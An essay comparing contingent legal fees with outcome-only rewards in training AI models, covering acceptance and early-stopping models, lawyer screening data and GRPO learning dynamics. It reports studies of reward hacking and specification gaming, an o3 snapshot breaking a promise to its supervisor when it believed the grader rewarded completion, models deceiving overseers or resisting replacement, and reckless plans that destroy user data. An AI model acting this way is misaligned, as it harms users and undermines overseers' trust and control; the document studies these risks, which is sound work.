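# How Rewarding Only Success Shapes the Risks AI Agents Take and the Tasks They Choose

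## Payment and reward for success only

A contingent fee is a lawyer's fee that the client owes only if the case brings in money, and it is usually a share of that money. Lawyers in the United States handle nearly all personal injury cases this way. Developers use a comparable rule to train AI models. A model attempts a task, a program checks the final result, and the attempt earns a reward of 1 if the result passes and 0 if it fails. Economists have studied contingent fees for decades and largely agree that they make some cases more attractive to lawyers than others, affect how long lawyers keep working, and leave some of the risk with the client. Whether rewarding only success has the same effects on AI models is a newer question, and the answer depends partly on how the two arrangements differ.

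### Hourly and contingent fees

An hourly fee is a fixed rate multiplied by the hours the lawyer works, and the client owes it whether the case is won or lost. Under a contingent fee, the lawyer instead receives a share of any money recovered, which lawyer and client agree on in writing at the outset. The Florida Bar's *Consumer Pamphlet* (2018) lists Florida's limits for injury cases: one third of the first million dollars if the case settles before the defendant files an answer, 40% if it ends later, and smaller percentages of anything above a million. A Florida client who loses owes no contingent fee but still owes court filing fees and witness expenses unless the contract says otherwise.

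Engstrom and Holland-Stergar (2026), in *Competition and Contingency Fees*, report that contingent fees finance about 96% of American personal injury litigation, and that lawyers' share of the recovery has stayed at around 33%. In their account, the lawyer also acts as a bank, by advancing expenses that can reach five or six figures, and as an insurer, because a lawyer who loses goes unpaid and generally absorbs those expenses.

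The economic case for paying by results assumes that the client cannot watch or judge the work. Economists call the client the principal and the worker the agent. Moral hazard is the agent's temptation to slack when nobody can observe their effort. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates this with a goldmine. A find is worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the large find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the owner can expect $1,000. If the owner instead pays $100 for a large find and nothing for a small one, hard work becomes worthwhile for the miner and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

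Paying lawyers is harder than paying miners, because someone must also decide which claims to bring and when to stop working on them. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (2001), in *Aligning the Interests of Lawyers and Clients*, argue that a lawyer on an hourly fee may bring a case that the client would be better off dropping, spend too many hours on it and turn down a settlement that the client should take. They argue that a lawyer on a contingent fee may instead decline a case worth bringing, or bring it and spend too little time on it. Reeves, in *Contingency Exigency* (2011), calls the problem with contingent fees "insurmountable" unless the lawyer's percentage is unreasonably high. Defenders of the contingent fee don't usually claim that it aligns the interests of lawyer and client perfectly. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar quote a federal judge, Frank Easterbrook, who granted that the alignment is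 imperfect but thought it better than the outright conflict of interest that hourly fees may create.

### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an AI system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. In rough outline, a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, receives a problem and makes one complete try at it, called an attempt. A verifier, the program or test that decides whether an attempt succeeded, assigns the reward. For a mathematics problem, the verifier may compare the final answer with a stored key, and for a programming task it may run the code against tests. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the steps in high-scoring attempts a little more probable. Many rounds of this produce a policy, the rule that determines what the system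 does in each situation. In practice, the policy is the trained model itself.

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward scores intermediate steps, such as each line of a proof. Scoring each step can expose a correct answer that rests on bad reasoning, but a person or program has to judge every step, which is a lot of work on a task with hundreds of steps. An outcome reward needs only one check at the end. A process reward differs from an hourly fee because it is given only for steps that a grader approves, whereas an hourly fee pays for time whether or not it was well spent.

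*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) provides a practical example of the set-up. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for 120 steps on 750 short factual questions per run. They used GRPO, which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if the grader rejected it. The models could also earn 0.5 by answering "I don't know", an option that many training runs lack.

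### A model of the decision to accept

Suppose an agent receives a share *a* of a value *V* if the work succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success is *p*, and the effort costs the agent *c*. The agent's expected payment is *apV*, so an agent who cares only about money accepts the work only if

*apV* > *c*.

The work is worth doing for the principal and agent together whenever *pV* > *c*. The two conditions differ by the factor *a*, and the first prediction follows from that difference.

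Suppose a lawyer who receives one third of any award is considering a claim with an even chance of success. The case needs 50 hours, and the lawyer could earn $150 an hour elsewhere, so *c* is $7,500. If the claim is worth $60,000, the expected fee is $10,000 and the lawyer accepts. If it is worth $30,000, the expected fee is $5,000 and the lawyer refuses, even though the claim's expected value is $15,000, twice the cost of pursuing it. Claims with even odds are worth bringing from $15,000 upwards, but the lawyer refuses any below $45,000. The lawyer also refuses some riskier claims that are worth bringing. A 12.5% chance of success would be enough to cover the cost of the $60,000 case, but the lawyer needs a chance above 37.5%.

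A higher percentage would narrow the gap. At 50% the lawyer would break even on the $30,000 claim, and at 100% the lawyer would decide efficiently, but the client would have no reason to sue. In practice the percentage hardly varies. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar argue that this leaves some people without a lawyer even though they have good claims, because the claims are risky or need a lot of work. So under this model, the agent accepts work with a large expected payment relative to its cost and refuses some work that is worth doing.

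The same reasoning applies hour by hour once the lawyer has taken the case. The economist Patricia Danzon, in a formal model of the contingent fee, first describes a well-informed client who pays by the hour. This client buys the lawyer's time up to the point where one more hour adds to the expected recovery exactly what the hour costs:

d(*pA*)/d*L* = *w*,

where *A* is the award, *L* the lawyer's hours and *w* the hourly wage. A lawyer who keeps only the fraction *a* of the recovery, and whose client cannot check the hours, chooses *L* to maximise the lawyer's own profit. That lawyer stops where *a* times the left-hand side equals *w*. At $150 an hour and a one-third fee, the client would want work to go on as long as an hour adds more than $150 to the expected recovery, and the lawyer stops once it adds less than $450. Ten more hours that would raise the expected recovery by $3,000 cost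 $1,500 and bring the lawyer $1,000, so they go unworked. The prediction is early stopping: the agent quits when its own share of the next gain falls below the cost of getting it.

No term in *apV* represents what happens when the work fails. The fee is zero whether a failure leaves the client where they started or with a large bill for court costs. In either case the lawyer loses the hours worked and usually the expenses advanced, but that loss does not grow with the harm to the client, so the arrangement leaves the lawyer indifferent to how bad a failure is.

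Rewarding only success can train an AI agent to choose a plan that is worse for the user. Suppose a cautious plan succeeds 60% of the time and does no harm when it fails, while a reckless plan succeeds 65% of the time and destroys the user's data when it fails. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the cautious plan averages 0.60 and the reckless plan 0.65, so training favours the reckless one. If success is worth *V* to the user and the data is worth *D*, the reckless plan gains 0.05*V* and loses 0.35*D* relative to the cautious one, so it is better for the user only if *D* is less than a seventh of *V*. A penalty of more than one seventh of a point for destroying data would reverse the ranking in training, but someone has to anticipate the damage and build a verifier that detects it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* mentions the general hazard that a system optimising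 an approximate reward may overlook side effects.

### What changes when the agent is a model

Several terms in the lawyer's formula change when the agent is a language model, most importantly the cost, *c*. The lawyer's $7,500 cost came from hours that could have been sold to other clients. A model in training has no other clients and pays nothing for its time, so *c* is zero unless the developers cap the length of an attempt or subtract something for computing time. When *c* is zero, any task with some chance of success is worth accepting, and any further gain, however small, is worth the work. Selective acceptance and early stopping therefore no longer follow from the formula. If trained models do show them, there must be another explanation, perhaps length limits or the way a training algorithm weights hard and easy problems. Indifference to the size of a failure does not depend on *c*,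 so it still applies to the model.

A model in training also does not usually choose its problems. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* drew its questions from three public datasets and required the models to respond to each one. The closest thing to turning down a case was responding "I don't know", which earned a certain 0.5. The acceptance rule applies to that choice, with the 0.5 given up by answering corresponding to *c*. Answering has the higher expected reward only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

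A lawyer on a contingency fee earns twice as much from a claim twice as large, but an outcome reward is typically 1 for any success, trivial or valuable. A model that could choose its tasks under such a reward would have reason to look for easy ones, whether or not they were important.

The derivation depends on the lawyer wanting the fee, but a trained model need not want its reward. The reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the model's parameters, and the model can go through training without ever seeing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to collect the coin. Training reinforces whatever accompanied success,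 which may or may not include thoughts about reward.

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, found evidence that a model's beliefs about what is rewarded can affect its behaviour. They worked with snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from its training, taken before any safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set reversed the two. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late snapshot's gap is strong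 evidence that its behaviour depended on beliefs about reward, and the early snapshot's smaller gap suggests that this dependence grew during training. The models were unfinished, so the result does not establish that released models behave the same way.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means satisfying the verifier without doing the task. For example, a model can pick up a habit of skipping difficult software tests because skipping once worked, without representing reward at all. A model that constantly thinks about what the grader will reward may still do honest work if it believes honest work will score well.

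### Three routes from money to behaviour

Payment or reward can affect how an AI system behaves through training, through incentives that someone describes to the trained model, and through the revenue of the company that sells it. People often fail to distinguish these effects, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Training has the clearest effect because it changes the policy itself, and the change lasts after the rewards stop. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested leading models on coding and other tasks, found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate at which models exploited flaws in a task's specification. The models didn't need to be told about a reward during the test for their past rewards to affect their behavior.

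Describing an incentive to a finished model is a different intervention, because it changes only the text the model reads. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran two models on 60 personal-assistant tasks, for a total of 240 runs, and found that incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that gave the agent more computing resources raised success on the hardest family of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. I would not read this increase as a response to incentives, because more resources can improve performance without any change in motivation.

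The null result doesn't rule out a small effect, which a trial of this size can miss. The model may also not have believed what the prompt promised. Højmark and colleagues avoided prompts because a capable model may treat a stated reward as a test and do what it infers the tester wants. Their late snapshot responded strongly to a belief about reward that it had absorbed in training, which is evidence against models being generally indifferent to incentives.

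When a vendor earns more from one kind of behaviour, its staff can change the agent's training, default settings or underlying model to encourage it. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) points out that charging by the token, the unit of text that a model processes, can favour wordiness, while a flat subscription can favour cheaper and worse work. The paper's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose creator traced a decline on complex engineering tasks to two design changes. One let the model decide how long to think, and the other set its default effort to a middle level. The company made both changes, which save it computing costs but also shorten the user's wait, so its motive is open to argument.

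### Does principal-agent theory apply to AI?

Rauba and colleagues argue that principal-agent theory applies to AI agents. The theory requires an agent that knows things the principal does not and whose goals may differ from the principal's. An AI agent works from documents and intermediate results that its supervisor never sees, its parameters are nearly impossible to interpret, and checking everything it did could take longer than doing the task. As evidence that its goals may differ, they cite experiments in which models deceived their overseers or resisted replacement. They conclude that economics already has names for much of what AI researchers call scheming, the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal. Misbehaving out of sight is moral hazard, and concealing what kind of system one is until after deployment is adverse selection, as when a used-car seller knows about a faulty engine and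 the buyer does not.

One objection to applying economic models to AI is that they assume agents who maximise their own utility. Rauba and colleagues reply that this assumption suits AI better than people, since developers explicitly train these systems to optimise an objective. But optimising a system for reward does not make reward the system's own objective, as the agent that ran past the coin shows. Rauba and colleagues also concede that it is unclear what a contract with a language model would be.

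Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen treat an AI agent as maximising the user's payment minus the cost of the work. They acknowledge that this partly conflates the agent with the company that provides it, but argue that the agent may acquire the company's priorities through design or training, and that the assumption will fit better as models improve. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) builds a full model of a similar kind, in which an agent receives a share of the value it produces and chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to use. Simple learning algorithms acting as principal and agent settled close to the contracts that the theory predicts. This supports the mathematics, but the agent's response to payment is an assumption of the model.

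Experiments with language models in the agent's role give less clear results. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an online shopping task in which models faced principals with competing aims. Their choices varied with who knew what, as the theory predicts, but a model's alignment training could override the current user's preference. In another experiment, models chose enforceable incentive contracts over arrangements based on trust, and more deliberation brought their behaviour closer to the economic prediction. This agreement with theory is ambiguous because the models' training data includes economics textbooks.

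A more promising line drops the idea that the model is an employee and treats the reward itself as the contract. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) traces this reading to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who in 2019 explained reward hacking as a case of incomplete contracting. Contracts leave out contingencies that nobody foresaw or could describe, and so do rewards. In the example of the two plans, the missing clause was about the data. This version of the theory assumes only that training pushes behaviour towards whatever is rewarded, and it needs no assumption about what the model wants. However, gaps are a bigger problem for rewards than for human contracts. Courts, professional rules and ordinary decency fill many of the gaps in an agreement between a lawyer and a client, but a model has only as much of that background as its training happened to give it.

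## How contingent-fee lawyers choose their cases

Lawyers who work for contingent fees turn away more potential clients than they accept. Under the acceptance model, they refuse a claim if it will probably fail, or if it will probably succeed but bring in too little to cover the work. The first kind of refusal spares a defendant and a court a weak lawsuit, while the second leaves someone with a good claim and nobody to bring it. Whether this screening is useful or harmful depends largely on how often each kind of refusal occurs.

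### How many clients lawyers refuse

In 1995 the political scientist Herbert Kritzer surveyed Wisconsin lawyers who did contingent-fee work, and reported the results in *Seven Dogged Myths Concerning Contingency Fees*. He received 511 usable replies, an estimated response rate of 48%. In their replies, 455 of the lawyers said how many potential clients had contacted them in the past year and how many they had agreed to represent. On average they accepted 46%, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Think You Know Lawyers?* (1997). Kritzer later adjusted the average to 49% because too few lawyers in general practice had replied.

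Lawyers accepted 34% of all inquiries. For a person looking for a lawyer, this is a better measure than an average across lawyers, which gives a practice with ten inquiries a year the same weight as one with a thousand. People can try more than one lawyer, so fewer than 66% of them end up without one. Practices with up to 75 inquiries a year accepted about half, and those with 76 to 1,000 accepted a little over a third. The seven practices with more than 1,000 accepted only 8%, and they received almost a quarter of all inquiries.

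Busy practices may be choosier because they have better cases waiting, so they give up more by spending an hour on a poor one. They may also attract weaker claims. Lawyers at one firm that advertised on television told Kritzer they got ten or more calls a day while the ads ran, and were happy to get two or three cases from a week of calls.

Kritzer also asked why lawyers refused cases. The most common reason was doubtful liability, meaning doubt that the defendant was legally at fault. The table shows each reason's share of refused cases. Only the first column includes the seven largest practices.

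| Reason for refusal | All practices | Up to 75 inquiries a year | 76 to 1,000 inquiries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful liability | 47% | 35% | 43% |
| Damages too low | 17% | 23% | 22% |
| Both of these | 13% | 20% | 13% |
| Outside the lawyer's field | 11% | 12% | 10% |
| Other | 11% | 11% | 12% |

*Kritzer Contingency Fee Article* (2003), a post on the legal-ethics blog ethicalEsq, objects that the respondents selected themselves. About half of the eligible lawyers didn't reply, and those who did had a stake in how contingent fees looked and chose which of their cases to describe. That choice of cases affects Kritzer's fee figures more than his acceptance rates, which covered a whole year's inquiries. The rest of the objection is fair, and lawyers who wanted to look like responsible gatekeepers may have exaggerated how many people they refused. But a later survey of Texas plaintiffs'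 lawyers, which Kritzer cites, found even lower acceptance rates, averaging 27% and ranging from 35% among lawyers with the most routine cases to 18% among those with the largest. The post also agrees that injury lawyers screen cases all the time.

Law firms' own records are less open to this objection. *The Economics of Plaintiff-Side Personal Injury Practice* (Hyman, Black and Silver, 2015) uses data on about 43,000 successful cases from 124 firms in four states. One of these firms, which advertises heavily on television and radio, also tracked the people who contacted it. Its staff rejected 45% of roughly 517,000 callers during the first call. The firm kept about 25,000 cases and referred about 260,000 to other firms. The managing partner estimated that those firms accepted about a fifth of the referrals, so at most 15% of callers ended up with a lawyer. About half of the accepted cases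 recovered money. These figures come from one firm that was willing to share its records, and its advertising probably drew many hopeless inquiries, so 15% may be low for the profession as a whole.

### Filtering out weak claims

A lawyer paid by the hour earns the same rate on a weak case as on a strong one, so has less reason to refuse it. If contingent fees filter out weak claims, laws that restrict those fees should let more weak claims through. Helland and Tabarrok (2003) tested this in two ways in *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation*. They compared states using 1992 data and a difference-in-differences test, which compares gaps between groups instead of raw levels, so lasting differences between states are less likely to distort the result. They also examined medical malpractice claims in Florida before and after a state law limited contingent fees. They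 concluded that hourly fees encourage low-quality suits and delay settlement.

*Give the Lawyer his Cut* (2005), a Marginal Revolution blog post by Tabarrok, reports that plaintiffs dropped 18% of cases before trial without a settlement in states that restricted contingent fees, compared with 5% in states where lawyers could take their usual third. It also reports that malpractice cases took 22% longer to settle in the states with restrictions. In Florida, settlement time rose by 13% in the 300 days after the state's limit took effect in 1985.

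Tabarrok interprets the gap between 18% and 5% as a sign that lawyers free to charge a third had already rejected weak claims. That interpretation depends on lawyers switching to hourly fees when the law lowers their percentage, because weak claims increase only if they switch. If they keep working for contingent fees, the acceptance model predicts that they will become choosier, since each case now pays them less. Giacalone (2005), in *fees of the assumption*, approvingly quotes the legal commentator Walter Olson, who doubted that lawyers switch. Tabarrok (2005), in *More on Contingent Fees*, defended the assumption that they do with an analogy to a ban on tips for waiters, and had told a reporter that no economist would disagree with it. Whatever the incentive to switch, many injured people can't afford an hourly fee, so finding out how much lawyers switch requires data rather than an analogy.

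A dropped case also may not be a weak one. A lawyer who gets a smaller percentage has more reason to abandon a sound claim as costs rise, and that claim would look the same in the figures as a weak one. The Florida series doesn't rely on comparing states, but other changes around 1985 could also have slowed settlements there. The two tests are good evidence that fee limits made litigation slower and more wasteful, but weaker evidence that contingent fees keep bad claims out of court.

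### Strong claims that don't pay

In a 2005 monograph, Tabarrok and Helland advise that anyone turned down by a contingent-fee lawyer should infer that their case has little chance of winning. Kritzer's table suggests that this inference is often wrong. In 17% of refusals the only problem was low damages, and in another 11% the case fell outside the lawyer's field.

In medical malpractice especially, a lawyer's refusal to take a case doesn't show that the case is weak. Joanna Shepherd's *Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System* surveyed 259 lawyers who mainly represented malpractice plaintiffs. More than 75% said that they rejected over 90% of the cases they screened, mainly because of insufficient damages and high expenses. More than half would refuse a case they were almost certain to win unless they expected damages of at least $250,000. For a less certain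 case, most wanted at least $500,000.

These thresholds are close to what the acceptance model predicts. Shepherd reports that many lawyers assume expenses of about $100,000 for a malpractice case, before counting their own time. One third of $250,000 is about $83,000, so even a sure win at that threshold might not cover the expenses. If "less certain" means even odds, a $500,000 case has the same expected fee as a certain $250,000 one. Taking a patient with a $100,000 injury would therefore make little financial sense for most of these lawyers, even with overwhelming proof of negligence.

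A survey that Shepherd cites comes closer to isolating the effect of money. Researchers asked Texas lawyers in 2000 and again in 2006 whether they would accept three hypothetical malpractice clients. Between the two surveys, the state capped noneconomic damages, which compensate for harms such as pain and disfigurement, at $250,000. All three clients had facial disfigurement but different economic losses. The 60 lawyers who answered both times became less willing to accept each client, and the drop was largest for clients with low economic losses. The claims had not changed, so doubts about their merit probably don't explain the drop.

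The same arithmetic puts people without earnings at a disadvantage. Shepherd gives the example of a claim for $50,000 in economic losses and $500,000 in noneconomic damages, from which a lawyer charging a 33% fee would earn $181,500. A $250,000 cap on noneconomic damages reduces the fee to $99,000, but the case costs just as much to bring. Children, retired people and stay-at-home parents often have claims like this because they have lost little or no income.

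Shepherd's survey has the same weakness as Kritzer's, probably to a greater degree. She emailed 23,026 addresses, many of them out of date or belonging to lawyers in other fields, and could not calculate a response rate. In the published version, Shepherd (2014) acknowledges that lawyers worried about their practice may have been more likely to answer. She also notes that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence file a claim. Refusals by lawyers can explain only part of that, since some of these patients never contact a lawyer. The dollar thresholds are more reliable, because they follow from costs that lawyers know well and because an earlier survey also found that over half of malpractice lawyers had a minimum of $250,000.

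### Income and race

Poorer neighborhoods in New York City bring more contingent-fee claims than richer ones, the opposite of what we would expect if lawyers avoided people on low incomes because their economic losses are small. Courts there require contingent-fee lawyers to file a closing statement for every injury, property damage or wrongful death case, including those that settle before a lawsuit or recover nothing. In *Contingent Fees and Access to Justice*, Helland and Klerman (2024) matched statements filed by lawyers in Manhattan and the Bronx between 2003 and 2013 to the income and racial make-up of the clients' zip codes. The average zip code had 3.55 claims a year per 1,000 residents. Each additional $10,000 in median household income was associated with 0.335 fewer claims per 1,000 residents, almost 10% of the average, and the richest quarter of zip codes had about 40% fewer claims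 than the poorest quarter.

The gap nearly disappeared for large claims. Among cases that recovered more than $100,000, an additional $10,000 of income was associated with only 2% fewer claims. Helland and Klerman suggest that a small recovery is worth more to a poor person, who also loses less in wages by pursuing it. They also found that higher injury rates explain part of the gap, since poorer people are more likely to work dangerous jobs, use older products and live on unsafe streets. At the same income, Black and Hispanic residents claimed more often than white residents. This difference was also concentrated in smaller claims and partly explained by accident rates. There was some evidence that Asian Americans claimed less often than whites.

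In the New York data, about 45% of claims recovered something but no more than $20,000, and about 19% recovered nothing, so lawyers in ordinary injury work do accept many small cases. A one-third fee on $20,000 is less than $7,000, which may be enough for a car accident that an insurer settles quickly, but not for a malpractice case with $100,000 of expenses. Lawyers turn clients away when the claim is too small relative to the cost of bringing it, and that ratio is worst in malpractice.

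Lawyers may still refuse poor people more often than others, because the New York figures count only people whom a lawyer accepted. A neighbourhood with many injuries can produce both many claims and many refusals. Helland and Klerman adjusted for accidental deaths and car accidents, but these are only a rough measure of how many people had a claim to bring. Contingent fees do seem to have given poor people access to lawyers for ordinary injury claims. The evidence is weaker for malpractice, where earlier research found that poor patients make fewer claims than others, while Helland and Klerman's data suggest that they make more.

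### What the lawyer stands to lose

Kritzer's slides, *American Contingency Fees*, list three risks for the lawyer besides losing the case: the recovery may be small, the work may take more time and money than expected, and payment may take years to arrive. Most cases recover something, so these risks often matter more than the risk of losing. In one case Kritzer observed, a lawyer first demanded $200,000 and settled for $60,000 just before trial, after about 300 hours of work. The fee was $20,000, of which about $8,000 went on a paralegal's time. That left the lawyer about $40 an hour, compared with a nominal rate of $175, so the case was unprofitable for the lawyer even though the client won.

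Malpractice cases carry the most risk. Their median hourly return in Kritzer's Wisconsin data was minus $12, presumably because the lawyers' unrecovered expenses exceeded their fees in at least half of them.

A lawyer can bear these risks more easily than a client because the lawyer has many cases and the client usually has one. Consider again the $60,000 claim with even odds, a $20,000 fee for a win and a cost of $7,500. A single claim of this kind gains the lawyer $12,500 or loses $7,500, with equal probability. With *n* separate claims, the expected profit is

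*n*(*pF* − *c*),

where *F* is the fee for a win, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the result is likely to stray from that average, is

*F*√(*np*(1 − *p*)).

The expected profit grows in proportion to *n*, while the uncertainty grows only in proportion to the square root of *n*. With 100 such claims, the lawyer's expected profit is $250,000, and the lawyer loses money only if 37 or fewer succeed. The probability of a loss is about 0.6%, compared with 50% for a single claim.

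Real portfolios are riskier than this because claims vary in size. Hyman and colleagues found that a small share of cases brought in most of the fees at many firms. At the Texas firm they studied, the top 1% of successful cases, about 28 of 2,751, brought in 54% of the fees over 23 years. That is little more than one such case a year, so a firm in that position could go through several bad years even if it chose its cases well.

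Taking many cases doesn't help a lawyer if each is expected to lose money. Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of winning $300,000 and costs the same $7,500 to pursue. The expected fee is $5,000, so the lawyer loses $2,500 on average, and 100 such claims lose $250,000 on average. A lawyer paid by the hour could accept all 100 and earn the usual rate on each, because the clients would pay for the failures. Contingent-fee lawyers are restrained from pursuing long shots because they lose money when a case fails. An agent that loses nothing by failing, such as a model in training, lacks that restraint.

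In 2004 the Congressional Budget Office argued the opposite, that contingent fees encourage lawyers to accept many cases with a low probability of success and use the fees from those they win to cover their losses on the rest (quoted in Dwyer 2006, *Medical Malpractice Reform*). This can happen when the stakes are high enough. At $600,000, the 5% claim has an expected fee of $10,000 and becomes worth accepting. But the claim still has to pay on average, and Hyman and colleagues think that injury firms apply such a test, accepting only cases above a minimum expected value. In their account, firms then earn most of their income from a few large wins that they can only partly identify in advance. The high refusal rates fit this account better than the Budget Office's. So does the record of the firm that tracked its calls, which kept only the social security cases it was sure it could win and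 was paid in 99% of them.

### Who gains from screening

Contingent fees probably help courts, because a lawyer who would lose money on a hopeless lawsuit has a strong reason to discourage it early and for free. The alternatives have drawbacks too. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Kritzer argued that banning contingent fees would move the risk to clients and create a need for legal insurance that the poorest could not afford. He also argued that making the loser pay the winner's costs would force middle-class people to choose between giving up their claims and risking their savings.

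Contingent fees give clients with strong, valuable claims a lawyer and a source of finance, but these clients may pay too much. Giacalone argues that a standard percentage overcharges clients whose cases carry little risk, and estimates that injury lawyers win perhaps 90% of their cases. Hyman and colleagues' figure of about half is better documented, but it comes from one firm and its referral network. Whatever the average win rate, some clients can still be overcharged, because a client with a nearly certain claim often pays the same third as a client with a doubtful one.

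People with strong claims that are small relative to the cost of pursuing them clearly lose out. Shepherd cites a study in which malpractice claimants succeeded 34% of the time with a lawyer and 5.5% of the time without one. Part of that difference arises because lawyers choose the stronger cases. Even so, few malpractice victims have much chance of winning without a lawyer.

Lawyers seldom raise their percentage to make such claims worth accepting, and clients can't easily compare prices. Stanford Law School's *Are Contingency Fees Competitive?*, an interview with Engstrom and Holland-Stergar, reports that only 22 of 500 law firm websites gave any information about fees. Kritzer found that fees vary more than the usual one third suggests. In Wisconsin, the percentage depended on the stage the case reached in 31% of cases, and one lawyer would consider certain risky cases only if the fee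 was 50% at trial. But many of the fees Kritzer and Hyman and colleagues describe that differ from one third are lower, which doesn't help someone whose claim is already too small to interest a lawyer.

Laws that lower the percentage are likely to make this problem worse. Hyman and colleagues estimated what Florida's cap on malpractice fees would do if it applied to every case at the Illinois firm they studied. If the firm still accepted the same cases, its fees would fall by 45% and its clients would keep about 20% more money. The researchers doubt that it would accept the same cases. Large fees help keep such firms in business, and without them firms would probably accept fewer small cases, including many that the cap doesn't directly affect.

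## Which training problems language models learn to solve

Language models trained with outcome rewards often improve greatly on problems of moderate difficulty but make little progress on the hardest ones. A contingent-fee lawyer can end up with a similar record by turning away cases that are unlikely to pay, but the models attempt every problem that developers give them. Their uneven results come mostly from how the training algorithm turns rewards into changes to the model.

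### Learning from a group of attempts

Most research on this question uses GRPO, or group relative policy optimization. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, often eight, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's own reward:

*A* = *r* − *r̄*,

where *r* is the reward for the attempt, *r̄* is the group average and *A* is the advantage. Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the steps in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the steps in attempts with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

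A success is reinforced more strongly when it is rare. Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds. The average reward is 0.125, so the success has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has an advantage of −0.125. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.33, gives 2.65 and −0.38. If four of the eight succeed, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, which become 1 and −1 after the division.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, each reward equals the average (0 or 1), so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. *ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof of this, with one exception. Some developers add a KL penalty, which holds the model close to an earlier version of itself and can still change the parameters. The same thing happens with agents that use software tools, and *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls the affected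 tasks "zero-variance prompts". Penalizing wrong answers would not help when all eight attempts fail, because eight equal penalties would also make every advantage 0.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a group of eight contains both outcomes with probability

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸.

This is about 15% when *p* is 2% and about 99% when *p* is 50%. The total push also depends on *p*. A fraction *p* of the attempts succeed, each with an advantage of 1 − *p*, so the successes together push with a weight of *p*(1 − *p*), and the failures push equally in the opposite direction. This weight is largest when the model solves the problem half the time. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula for this weight to compare training methods.

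| Success rate | Groups of eight with both outcomes | Weight, compared with a 50% problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 15% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% | 36% |
| 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 36% |
| 98% | 15% | 8% |

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the weight to the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), which would raise the weight of a problem solved 2% of the time from 8% of the maximum to 28%. With groups of eight, it rises only to about 11%, because most groups still contain no success and rescaling has no effect on them.

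Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, warn that calculations like these are optimistic because attempts at the same question tend to fail in similar ways. If the attempts are separate draws from the same model, the success rate for that question already reflects this similarity. But the warning does apply to success rates averaged across questions. Suppose a model solves one of 25 problems half the time and never solves the other 24. Its average success rate is 2%, but only 4% of its groups contain both outcomes.

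Even a group of attempts that includes a success may mislead training. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), which studies agents on multi-turn tasks, points out that at low success rates the whole update depends on one or two attempts. If one of those reached the right answer by luck, training reinforces whatever the model happened to do.

### Hard problems in a mixture

Problems that a model fails on every attempt are common in practice. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used mathematics collection. The model failed all 32 attempts on more than half of the problems.

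The researchers then found problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. They trained copies of the model on 256 of these, either alone or together with easier problems that the model already solved about 30% of the time. The table gives results on the hard training problems and on AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds.

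| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |

Training on hard problems alone raised the model's success rate on them from just above zero to 13.6%. Adding 1,000 easy problems to the training mixture erased most of that gain. Pass@16 fell much less, which suggests that the model could still find solutions to many hard problems but had not learned to find them reliably.

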